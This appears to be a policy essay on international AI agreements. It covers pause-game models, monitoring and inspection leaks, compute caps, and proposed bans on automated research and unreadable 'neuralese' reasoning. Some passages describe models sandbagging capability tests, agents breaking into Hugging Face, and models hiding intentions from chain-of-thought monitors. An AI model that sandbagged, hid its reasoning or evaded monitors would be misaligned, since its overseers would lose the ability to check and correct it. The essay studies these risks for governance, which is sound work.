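A race is worth 1.0, so at month 18 the agreement is still just worth keeping. Cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.9 months, though an observer who watched only the capability gap would see no change. By month 24 the two countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would leave them worse off than racing.

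Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after cheating is discovered, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. The countries can also extend cooperation to month 25.5 by committing the follower to match the leader's safety research and verifying that it does, which makes the pause safer and so more valuable.

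These numbers may overstate the risk to Plan A's 60-month pause, because Gan assumes that a cheating follower can secretly run its whole programme. Under Plan A, the countries would move nearly all chips into data centres that they audit together, so a cheat would have only the chips it had hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

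The 98.5 per cent may be optimistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to look for hidden data centres, including satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that such methods can find most large sites today, but that small or deliberately hidden sites are much harder to detect. They estimate from production and ownership records that on the order of a million AI chips, about one in twenty, are unaccounted for.

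Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring also looks high. At the start of the pause, monitoring uses up 57 per cent of what each country gains from cooperating. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate for Plan A of single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent on the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the agreement would not end because of the cost of monitoring.

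### Unequal stakes and equal rivals

So far each country has expected half the control. If the leader expects more, the follower becomes harder to deter.

| Leader's share of control | Follower's payoff if both pause | Follower's payoff if both race | Response window needed (months) | Last month of cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 0.88 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
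| 60% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 11.2 | 2.9 |

Getting away with cheating is worth 3.2 to the follower in every row, because the follower would then have all the control. As its share shrinks, it gains more by cheating and less by cooperating, so it needs closer monitoring but will accept less of it. A shift of ten percentage points in the expected outcome of a race shortens the agreement by 16 months.

In the ban on X, Y and Z, the developer with the most to gain from the technique was the most likely to cheat. Under Gan's pause, it is the country that expects the smaller share. The pause preserves the countries' relative positions, so the country in the weaker position has more to gain by changing them.

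Equal capability creates a different problem by shortening the response window. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries will pay for at the baseline cost, though not at half that cost. If the two are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If merely being ahead is decisive, no amount of monitoring helps. If a cheater needs a lead equal to the first 12 months of progress at full speed, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a lead equal to the first six months is enough, cooperation can't begin.

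The agreement lasts longest when one country is well ahead in capability but expects a race to give it no more than half the control. Real countries are unlikely to be in that position, since a large lead should improve the leader's chances. Gan points out that the two effects would work against each other but doesn't link them in the model.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and the results are sensitive to the risks. In Gan's separate model of how AI develops, a race that begins when the pause would have begun carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, rather than 40. With that model's risks, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, but cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and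 10.4. If development at full speed carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, cooperation would be possible for only the first few days.

Overtaking a leader that has stopped may also not be enough for a cheat to win. In the same calculations, a leader that stopped for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because the leader's research is so much faster. Gan's dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side builds such AI.

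Even when the monitoring is sufficient and both countries have paid for it, it is still an equilibrium for both to race, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. The model shows when cooperation is possible, but not whether the countries would trust each other enough to choose it.

### A simpler test

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", reduce the problem to one inequality. They study AI chips with a sealed extra processor that can prove what the chip has computed or refuse to run forbidden computations. In their model, an agreement is worth 1 to each of two blocs and winning a race is worth W, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If one bloc breaks the agreement, both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise the bloc that cheated first wins with probability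 h. The agreement holds if

W × (1 − q) × h < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable that W is at most 1.5 and q is at least 10 per cent. The agreement then holds as long as the first bloc to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If the other bloc noticed and responded at once, that chance would be near 50 per cent, so monitoring only needs to prevent a fairly large head start.

They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. They also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth half as much as the agreement, instead of nothing, the limit falls from 74 to 61 per cent.

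The same inequality can show whether a bloc would join at all. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a bloc with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join. But with their example values, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that bloc, so it would narrowly refuse. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if the other bloc offered it a small concession. The weaker bloc expects only 0.27 from a race, so it would join readily.

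Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement is worth the same to both sides, so the stronger bloc gives up its advantage by joining and has more to gain by cheating. In Gan's model, the weaker side has more to gain by cheating because the pause lets the leader keep its advantage. Inspectors therefore need to watch the leader most closely under an agreement that makes the parties equal, and the follower under one that freezes their positions.

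Aarne and Petrie think an agreement is probably more secure when chips only report forbidden work than when they block it. If the chips only report, the other bloc can drop its own restraint as soon as it notices cheating. If the chips block forbidden work, a bloc that secretly finds a way round the lock can race while its rival's chips are still locked, which raises h. But when an agreement based on reporting breaks down, both blocs can immediately use all their chips, and the race that follows may be sudden and very dangerous.

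The inequality doesn't account for the cost of monitoring or for change over time. Growing compute would gradually raise h, since a head start of a few months would take a cheater further each year.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The biggest drawback of monitoring may be its intrusiveness rather than its expense. Inspectors who visit a data centre to rule out a forbidden training run may learn other things that its owner wants to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

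In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. The first state must be open enough for the second to detect cheating. But the more it reveals, the more the second state can gain by exploiting its weaknesses, until the second state does better by breaking the agreement. A stronger temptation to cheat requires more openness, and a deal becomes impossible when deterring cheating takes more openness than the first state can safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two could always reach a deal, because the second state could reward compliance with concessions. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections before the 2003 war because it feared the United States would use the results to overthrow its government, not because it had weapons to hide.

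The same trade-off could undo the ban on X, Y and Z. X gains only 1 a year from the ban, less the value of any secrets it loses to inspectors. Suppose that monitoring certain to detect cheating would leak secrets worth 1 a year to X, and that leaks fall in proportion to the chance of detection. At a 37 per cent chance, leaks reduce X's gain by 0.37 a year. X then has less to lose if the ban collapses, so deterring it takes a 58 per cent chance. Monitoring at that level leaks more, which raises the requirement to 88 per cent. The leaks at that level would leave X with so little gain that even certain detection would not deter it. If the monitoring leaked half as much, a 49 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Y gains 5 a year from the ban, so the leaks make almost no difference to Y.

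In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects this kind of spiral in AI negotiations. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute, which sites do national-security work and how a company organises its most valuable process. A government that fears this will restrict access. Opponents of the agreement at home and abroad will then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

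Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that make compliance easier to check can also make it easier to gain a military advantage from the same information. Daley adds that a country has to consider what a rival might infer from today's records using the AI available in a few years. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what information has left the site, but he says it is conjecture that such systems can work against a determined state.

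*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. It argues that states could separate the clusters that train the most advanced models from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other. It also argues that states would accept losing some secrets because they would gain so much from avoiding a race to superintelligence. But separate sites would protect military secrets better than commercial ones, since inspectors need to see the clusters that contain a company's training methods. And a state that gains as little from the treaty as X does from the ban would not accept losing many secrets.

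The loss of secrets might also justify the high cost of monitoring in Gan's model. The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and Coe and Vaynman consider the inspection budget negligible compared with the cost of arming. If each country also counted the secrets it would give away, its losses from monitoring could well exceed half of what it gains from the agreement.

### Rules that leave a rival outside

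If two countries can't agree on monitoring, one can still regulate its own labs, but *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that this can raise the risk to the world. The table gives the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science. The follower races throughout, and its labs learn about safety half as fast as the leader's.

| Rule for the leader's labs | Chance of catastrophe worldwide | Part that comes from the follower's labs |
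| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 13 points |
| A ceiling on each month's risk | 97% | 47 points |
| A delay before labs may use new models for research | 87% | 36 points |
| 5% of compute for making AI more capable, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points |
| A 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points |

Without the follower, the ceiling would cut the risk to the leader's country from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the delay would cut it to 68 per cent. But both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so there are two very dangerous programmes, rather than one, for longer. Fixed shares of compute spread the slowdown over the whole period, so more of it happens while AI is less dangerous.

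A rule that suits a country's labs can also make the country lose its lead. In Gan's model of three identical labs, the recommended share of compute for making AI more capable is only 0.06 per cent. If a foreign rival were racing, it would overtake labs that followed this rule after about 14 months. To keep the lead, the labs would have to use at least 0.85 per cent. If they don't increase their safety research, the share that keeps the lead with the least risk to the world is 2.5 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 57 per cent.

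In the b, c, n model, Y and Z gained from a pact even when X stayed outside and used the technique, because their restraint didn't help X do more harm. In Gan's model, restraint can help an outsider do more harm, because a slower leader gives the outsider time to catch up. A government that wants to regulate alone therefore has to consider both when its rule would slow its labs and by how much.

All these figures assume that the danger ends once either country completes the takeoff, for instance because the winner can then protect everyone. If the follower's labs continue anyway, the chance of catastrophe is about 99 per cent with or without the ceiling, and 86 per cent with fixed shares of compute.

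Bringing the follower into a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 29 to 27 per cent. But a leader that paused alone for longer would lose its lead, while both countries together can pause for 24 months. That lowers the risk to 7 per cent if the danger ends once the first country finishes, and to 79 per cent if it doesn't.

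## Does an equal compute limit bind unequal developers equally?

In the games so far, a developer either uses the restricted technique or doesn't. Under a compute limit, every developer can train up to the limit, but what each can build with that compute depends on how much it gets out of each operation. The same limit can therefore restrict one developer far more than another.

### Thresholds and caps

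Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties rather than forbid training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

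California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model above the threshold. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue levels, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

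*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any run of 10²² FLOP or more before it starts. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be housed in a monitored facility.

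Outsiders can't list exactly which developers each level reaches, because companies keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. His figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic's largest models may be well above 10²⁶ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud.

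If that estimate is right, California's law covers both companies, since a developer needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold, so most of this year's Claude models don't need one. McCandlish says the rules also didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

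The draft treaty would apply much more widely. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10²⁴. Both are below the European threshold but above the proposed cap, as were between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025. The monitoring level would cover small companies and university groups, because 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000, can perform 10²² operations in around a week.

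### How a cap can reverse the ranking

Suppose developer A plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and developer B plans one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but is twice as efficient per operation. A run's effective compute is its FLOP multiplied by its developer's efficiency. The table shows it in units of 10²⁶ FLOP at A's efficiency.

| Cap on each training run | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 6 |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 6 |
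| 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 6 |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 2 |

Without a cap, A leads by 10 to 6. A cap of 6 × 10²⁶ eliminates A's lead without restricting B, which planned to use only half that much. Under a cap of 10²⁶, B leads by 2 to 1. Once the cap is low enough to restrict both developers, they use the same amount of compute, so any difference between them comes from efficiency.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that lets us convert these ratios into time: the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, A's lead without a cap equals nearly six months of progress, and B's lead under a cap of 10²⁶ equals nearly eight. A developer that cares about its rank therefore has good reason to refuse the cap, unless it thinks the danger is great.

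If A joined, it would also be more tempted than B to cheat. It already has the chips for a training run ten times the permitted size, and another 10²⁶ FLOP would let it match B.

A threshold that only triggers duties has the opposite effect. If the threshold is 10²⁶, B can reach an effective compute of 2 without any duties, while A can reach only 1. An efficient developer therefore benefits from a high threshold for duties but from a low cap on training.

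Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish says this may affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their figures. If he is right, the lower threshold would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, so recommending it is some evidence that the company is sincere. Calling for a cap at the same level would be weaker evidence, because a cap would favour an efficient developer.

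Anthropic may not stay in B's position. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company could therefore support a cap while it lags in chips and oppose the same cap two years later.

### Does B's advantage survive at a smaller scale?

B's lead under a cap depends on its efficiency in a run of the capped size, which may differ from its efficiency in the larger run it had planned. Research on past progress suggests that some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones.

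Earlier work estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small language models, removing innovations one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations helped about equally at every size tested, and together these reduced compute by less than a factor of ten.

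Switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute at higher levels of performance. The older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they considered, compared with less than 100-fold for small runs. They conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from better algorithms.

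Their figures imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent each time compute quadruples. If B's method depended as strongly on scale, its twofold advantage at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink to about 1.4 at 10²⁶ and vanish at about 4 × 10²⁵. At the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, B would do best to use A's method, and the two would tie. If B's innovation instead helped equally at every scale, B would keep its twofold advantage at any cap. In both cases a moderate cap puts B ahead of A, but a very low cap might only erase A's lead.

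The draft treaty would also limit B's advantage directly. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would see all the training code. B would have to reveal its better method or stop using it, so B too would have a reason to object.

These experiments differ greatly from the training of a frontier model. The largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained to measure scaling had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and their study leaves out reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does not settle how much progress depends on scale, because direct evidence from training runs of very different sizes is lacking.

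Past progress may also have favoured large runs because developers expected more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit, researchers might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Some methods work better in small models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that paraphrasing scarce training text helps models with up to about 600 million parameters but does not help those with 7 billion or more. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than more compute, so progress below 10²⁶ has continued.

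### What erodes a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ only delays the model that A had planned to build with 10²⁷. A would reach the same capability after about 2.1 years, and B after about 1.5. To give the same protection, the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years, which is why the draft restricts research as well as compute.

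The cap might last longer if it slowed research too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in very small runs, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in about a decade. At that rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. If algorithms improved threefold each year, it would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true rate at the cap could lie anywhere between these two rates.

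Meanwhile, the cap restricts A more over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If A's plans grew at that pace, a cap of 10²⁶ would at first allow a tenth of the run A wanted, but only a 160th two years later. A would give up more each year for less protection, even before counting the growth in hidden compute that shortens Gan's agreements.

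The price of using AI falls faster still. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines of about 3-fold and 24-fold a year on two mathematics benchmarks, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in prices at a fixed performance. These figures mostly reflect the cost of running models, so they show how quickly a capability spreads once somebody has built it, not how fast a training cap erodes. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. That helps developers that are behind, including any that never joined the agreement.

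Lower compute needs also make secret projects easier. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine Plan A, which relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit the latest algorithms. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that one million AI chips, a hundred times as many, are unaccounted for.

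### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which uses compute for inference (running a trained model) rather than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to models that reason at length was worth a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though such models cost much more to run.

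A cap on training alone helps A, the developer with the most chips, because it leaves most of those chips free. A could use them to let its models reason for longer than B's chips allow. If that were worth more than a factor of two, A would regain its lead. So A has less reason to refuse a cap that ignores inference, but such a cap also does less to prevent dangerous capabilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including inference in the measure of compute.

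Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested a common limit on pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Such a limit would restrict what a developer achieves rather than how much compute it uses, so it would hold A and B to the same result despite their different efficiency. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index that show how much a model can improve after pretraining, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

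| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, whose strength came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. The limit would favour whichever developer was best at reinforcement learning. A compute limit that counts reinforcement learning, as California's threshold does, is harder to get around in this way.

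### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but the compute that went into the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total. New York's law originally covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law has no such clause.

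Distillation helps followers if they can buy access to a leader's model, but it can also help the leader. In 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The starting date of a cap therefore matters as much as its level. If A finishes its run of 10²⁷ FLOP before the cap takes effect, it can use the resulting model to help train every later one, and B can do the same only if A sells access. A would want the cap to start after that run, while B would want it to start earlier. The draft treaty could reduce A's advantage. Its definition of frontier methods includes data generation, so its technical body could keep distillation off the approved list, but that list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

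### Why limit compute at all?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use because they have to reserve it. This is why, as Pinsent Masons explains, providers are expected under the AI Act's recitals to know in advance that they will cross the threshold. An inspector can also stop a run that is heading past a cap before it produces a model.

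A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous capability", which each party might interpret in its own favour. A high threshold affects few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

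Measuring effective compute would seem fairer to A, since it would take B's efficiency into account. But B knows its own efficiency far better than A or a regulator does, and would gain by understating it. To check B's figure, inspectors would have to study the methods that B most wants to keep secret. By contrast, they can estimate the raw number of operations from the number, speed and running time of B's chips, without knowing B's algorithms.

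Regulators currently rely mostly on developers' own reports for even the raw amount of compute used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs. California's SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

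## What changes when the rule bans a capability or a research method?

A compute cap limits the computing power that goes into a model, so developers can offset it with better algorithms. A rule can also ban the dangerous AI itself, or the research that leads to it. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until developers can build it safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this among several similar proposals.

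Drafters can define what such a ban forbids in three ways.

| Definition | What an inspector observes | When | What a party can dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By outcome: AI that is superintelligent or could cause a catastrophe | The system's effects, or experts' forecasts of them | After the system exists, unless everyone accepts the forecasts | Whether the system is that dangerous, and whether its safeguards are good enough |
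| By measured capability: AI that passes a specified test | Test scores | Late in training or afterwards | Whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the test measures the danger |
| By method: a way of training models or doing research | Code, logs and records of experiments | Before or during training | Whether a new technique counts as the forbidden one |

### Outcomes and precursors

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted in September 2025, a corporate lawyer argues that outcome definitions come too late, because a court can't apply a law against "whatever could lead to human extinction" until the damage is done. The call on superintelligence avoids part of this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. But someone still has to decide which training runs need that proof, and a developer can always claim that its next model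 will fall short of superintelligence.

The lawyer recommends banning concrete precursors, as nuclear agreements do. The lawyer's examples are nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Only the test ban is a treaty prohibition; inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures as guides, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. For AI, the precursors might be a system's ability to copy itself unaided, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically.

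Several commenters reply that developers can design around a precise list of what is banned. One points to the US ban on assault weapons, which was based largely on how military a rifle looked and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. The same commenter notes that nuclear controls work because fissile material is hard to obtain unnoticed, whereas a better algorithm may require nothing scarce. About four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

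Another commenter, who has dealt with Japan's tax authority, says the agency deliberately keeps the limits of its rules vague and penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. That could work for developers under one government they all respect, but it would work less well between the United States and China, which have no common judge. If each country decides for itself what the spirit of the rule requires, honest disagreements will look like cheating, and false accusations make a ban much harder to sustain.

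A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so a rule based on measured capability is a weaker compromise than it seems. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have drawn it out, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability. Scher notes that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. The developer with the most to gain from a model therefore has a reason to prefer weak testing, and its rivals have a reason to distrust a low score.

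### A ban on automated AI research

The main fear about automated research is a loop in which each generation of AI builds a more capable successor, faster than people can check the results. A developer whose models already do much of its research would lose the most from a ban, and figures Anthropic published in September 2026 give some idea of how much.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

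So how much disruption a ban causes depends on the level at which it starts. A ban on level 5 would not affect anything Anthropic does today. A ban from level 4 up would require people to take back a quarter of the work, and a ban from level 3 up would disrupt nearly all of it.

Among three developers whose harms add up, such a ban benefits everyone only if the largest private gain is less than three times the smallest. Anthropic's August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Suppose AI speeds up the leading lab's research by 80 per cent, and a lab's gain is proportional to its speed-up. Every lab would then need a speed-up of at least 27 per cent for the ban to benefit all three. That is plausible for the largest American companies. OpenAI is also working to automate its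 research, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It is less plausible for a developer well behind them, given how little of Anthropic's research Claude led only six months earlier.

If one runaway loop anywhere would doom everyone, inequality matters much less, but the ban has to include everyone able to start such a loop. Developers that take the danger seriously would probably see a ban on level 5 this way. A ban on level 4 is a harder case because the leader would lose something it already has, and the harm from research that people still supervise is less clear.

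A pause would greatly set back a heavy user of automated research, so Anthropic's call for a way to pause is some evidence of sincerity. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic asked only for the option to pause. Asking for that option is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a ban now.

An inspector would have plenty of records. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and every action passed through a monitor before the agent could carry it out. The automation scores would be easier to dispute. Anthropic built its index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records, having Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and having a separate Claude model assign the automation levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).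 A rival could object to the choice of tasks, their weights or the model that assigned the levels. A developer could also get level 5 work recorded as level 4 by having somebody approve results without reading them.

### A ban on making reasoning unreadable

A language model processes text through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 100 in a frontier model, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*. To solve harder problems, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. People and monitoring software can also read this text, which is called the chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

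Developers can lose this safeguard by building models that feed their internal vectors (long lists of numbers) back through the layers instead of writing words. Researchers call this "neuralese", and nobody can yet read it reliably. Developers can also lose the safeguard by penalising a model for writing down bad intentions, which may teach it to hide the intentions and keep the behaviour.

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer fears that a rival will switch to a cheaper alternative. The paper discusses voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and suggests that the choice among them depends on the "monitorability tax", the cost to developers of readable reasoning compared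 with its benefit to society.

That comparison shows whether a ban would raise the total, but not whether each developer would accept it. All of them gain only if each developer's tax is more than the harm it would suffer from its own unreadable models and less than the harm it would suffer from all developers' unreadable models combined.

Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will lose by keeping reasoning readable instead of using neuralese. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a report co-author, describes an informal survey of technical AI safety people. Their median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time of AGI, though the guesses varied hugely. The co-author suspects that if the advantage exceeds roughly threefold, developers will abandon readable reasoning whatever they have agreed. If neuralese is three times as efficient, an outsider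 using it can match a leader that doesn't with a third of the leader's compute. If it is ten times as efficient, the outsider needs only a tenth, so the agreement has to include many more developers.

If neuralese made every developer more efficient by the same factor, forgoing it would leave their ranking unchanged. But OpenAI may currently be ahead. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor the model's reasoning. The press reported that Astra loops information through the same layers, a method called recurrent depth, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Olson's *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* describes the method as a commercial advantage that OpenAI was poised to be the first major company to bring to market.

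If OpenAI remained the only developer using its method, it would lose from a ban, at least when harms add up. But if it expects rivals to copy the method within months, it might gain from a ban, because it would also have their unreadable models to fear. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Olson adds that OpenAI has reportedly limited Astra's use of recurrence for that reason. A ban on using recurrence more than Astra does would therefore hurt OpenAI less than a ban on Astra's current use.

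The tax is also unequal because some developers have more spare compute than others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes one way to keep reasoning readable, which is to run a smaller model that reasons for longer. This uses extra inference compute, which a developer with spare chips can supply more easily than one that already struggles to serve its customers.

### Should developers promise a result or a method?

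In the forum thread *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant proposes a rule based on measured capability. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it could not complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. Testers would train or prompt the model to try its best, and the monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools that read the model's internal states. A developer confident that it could supervise neuralese could use this test to prove it.

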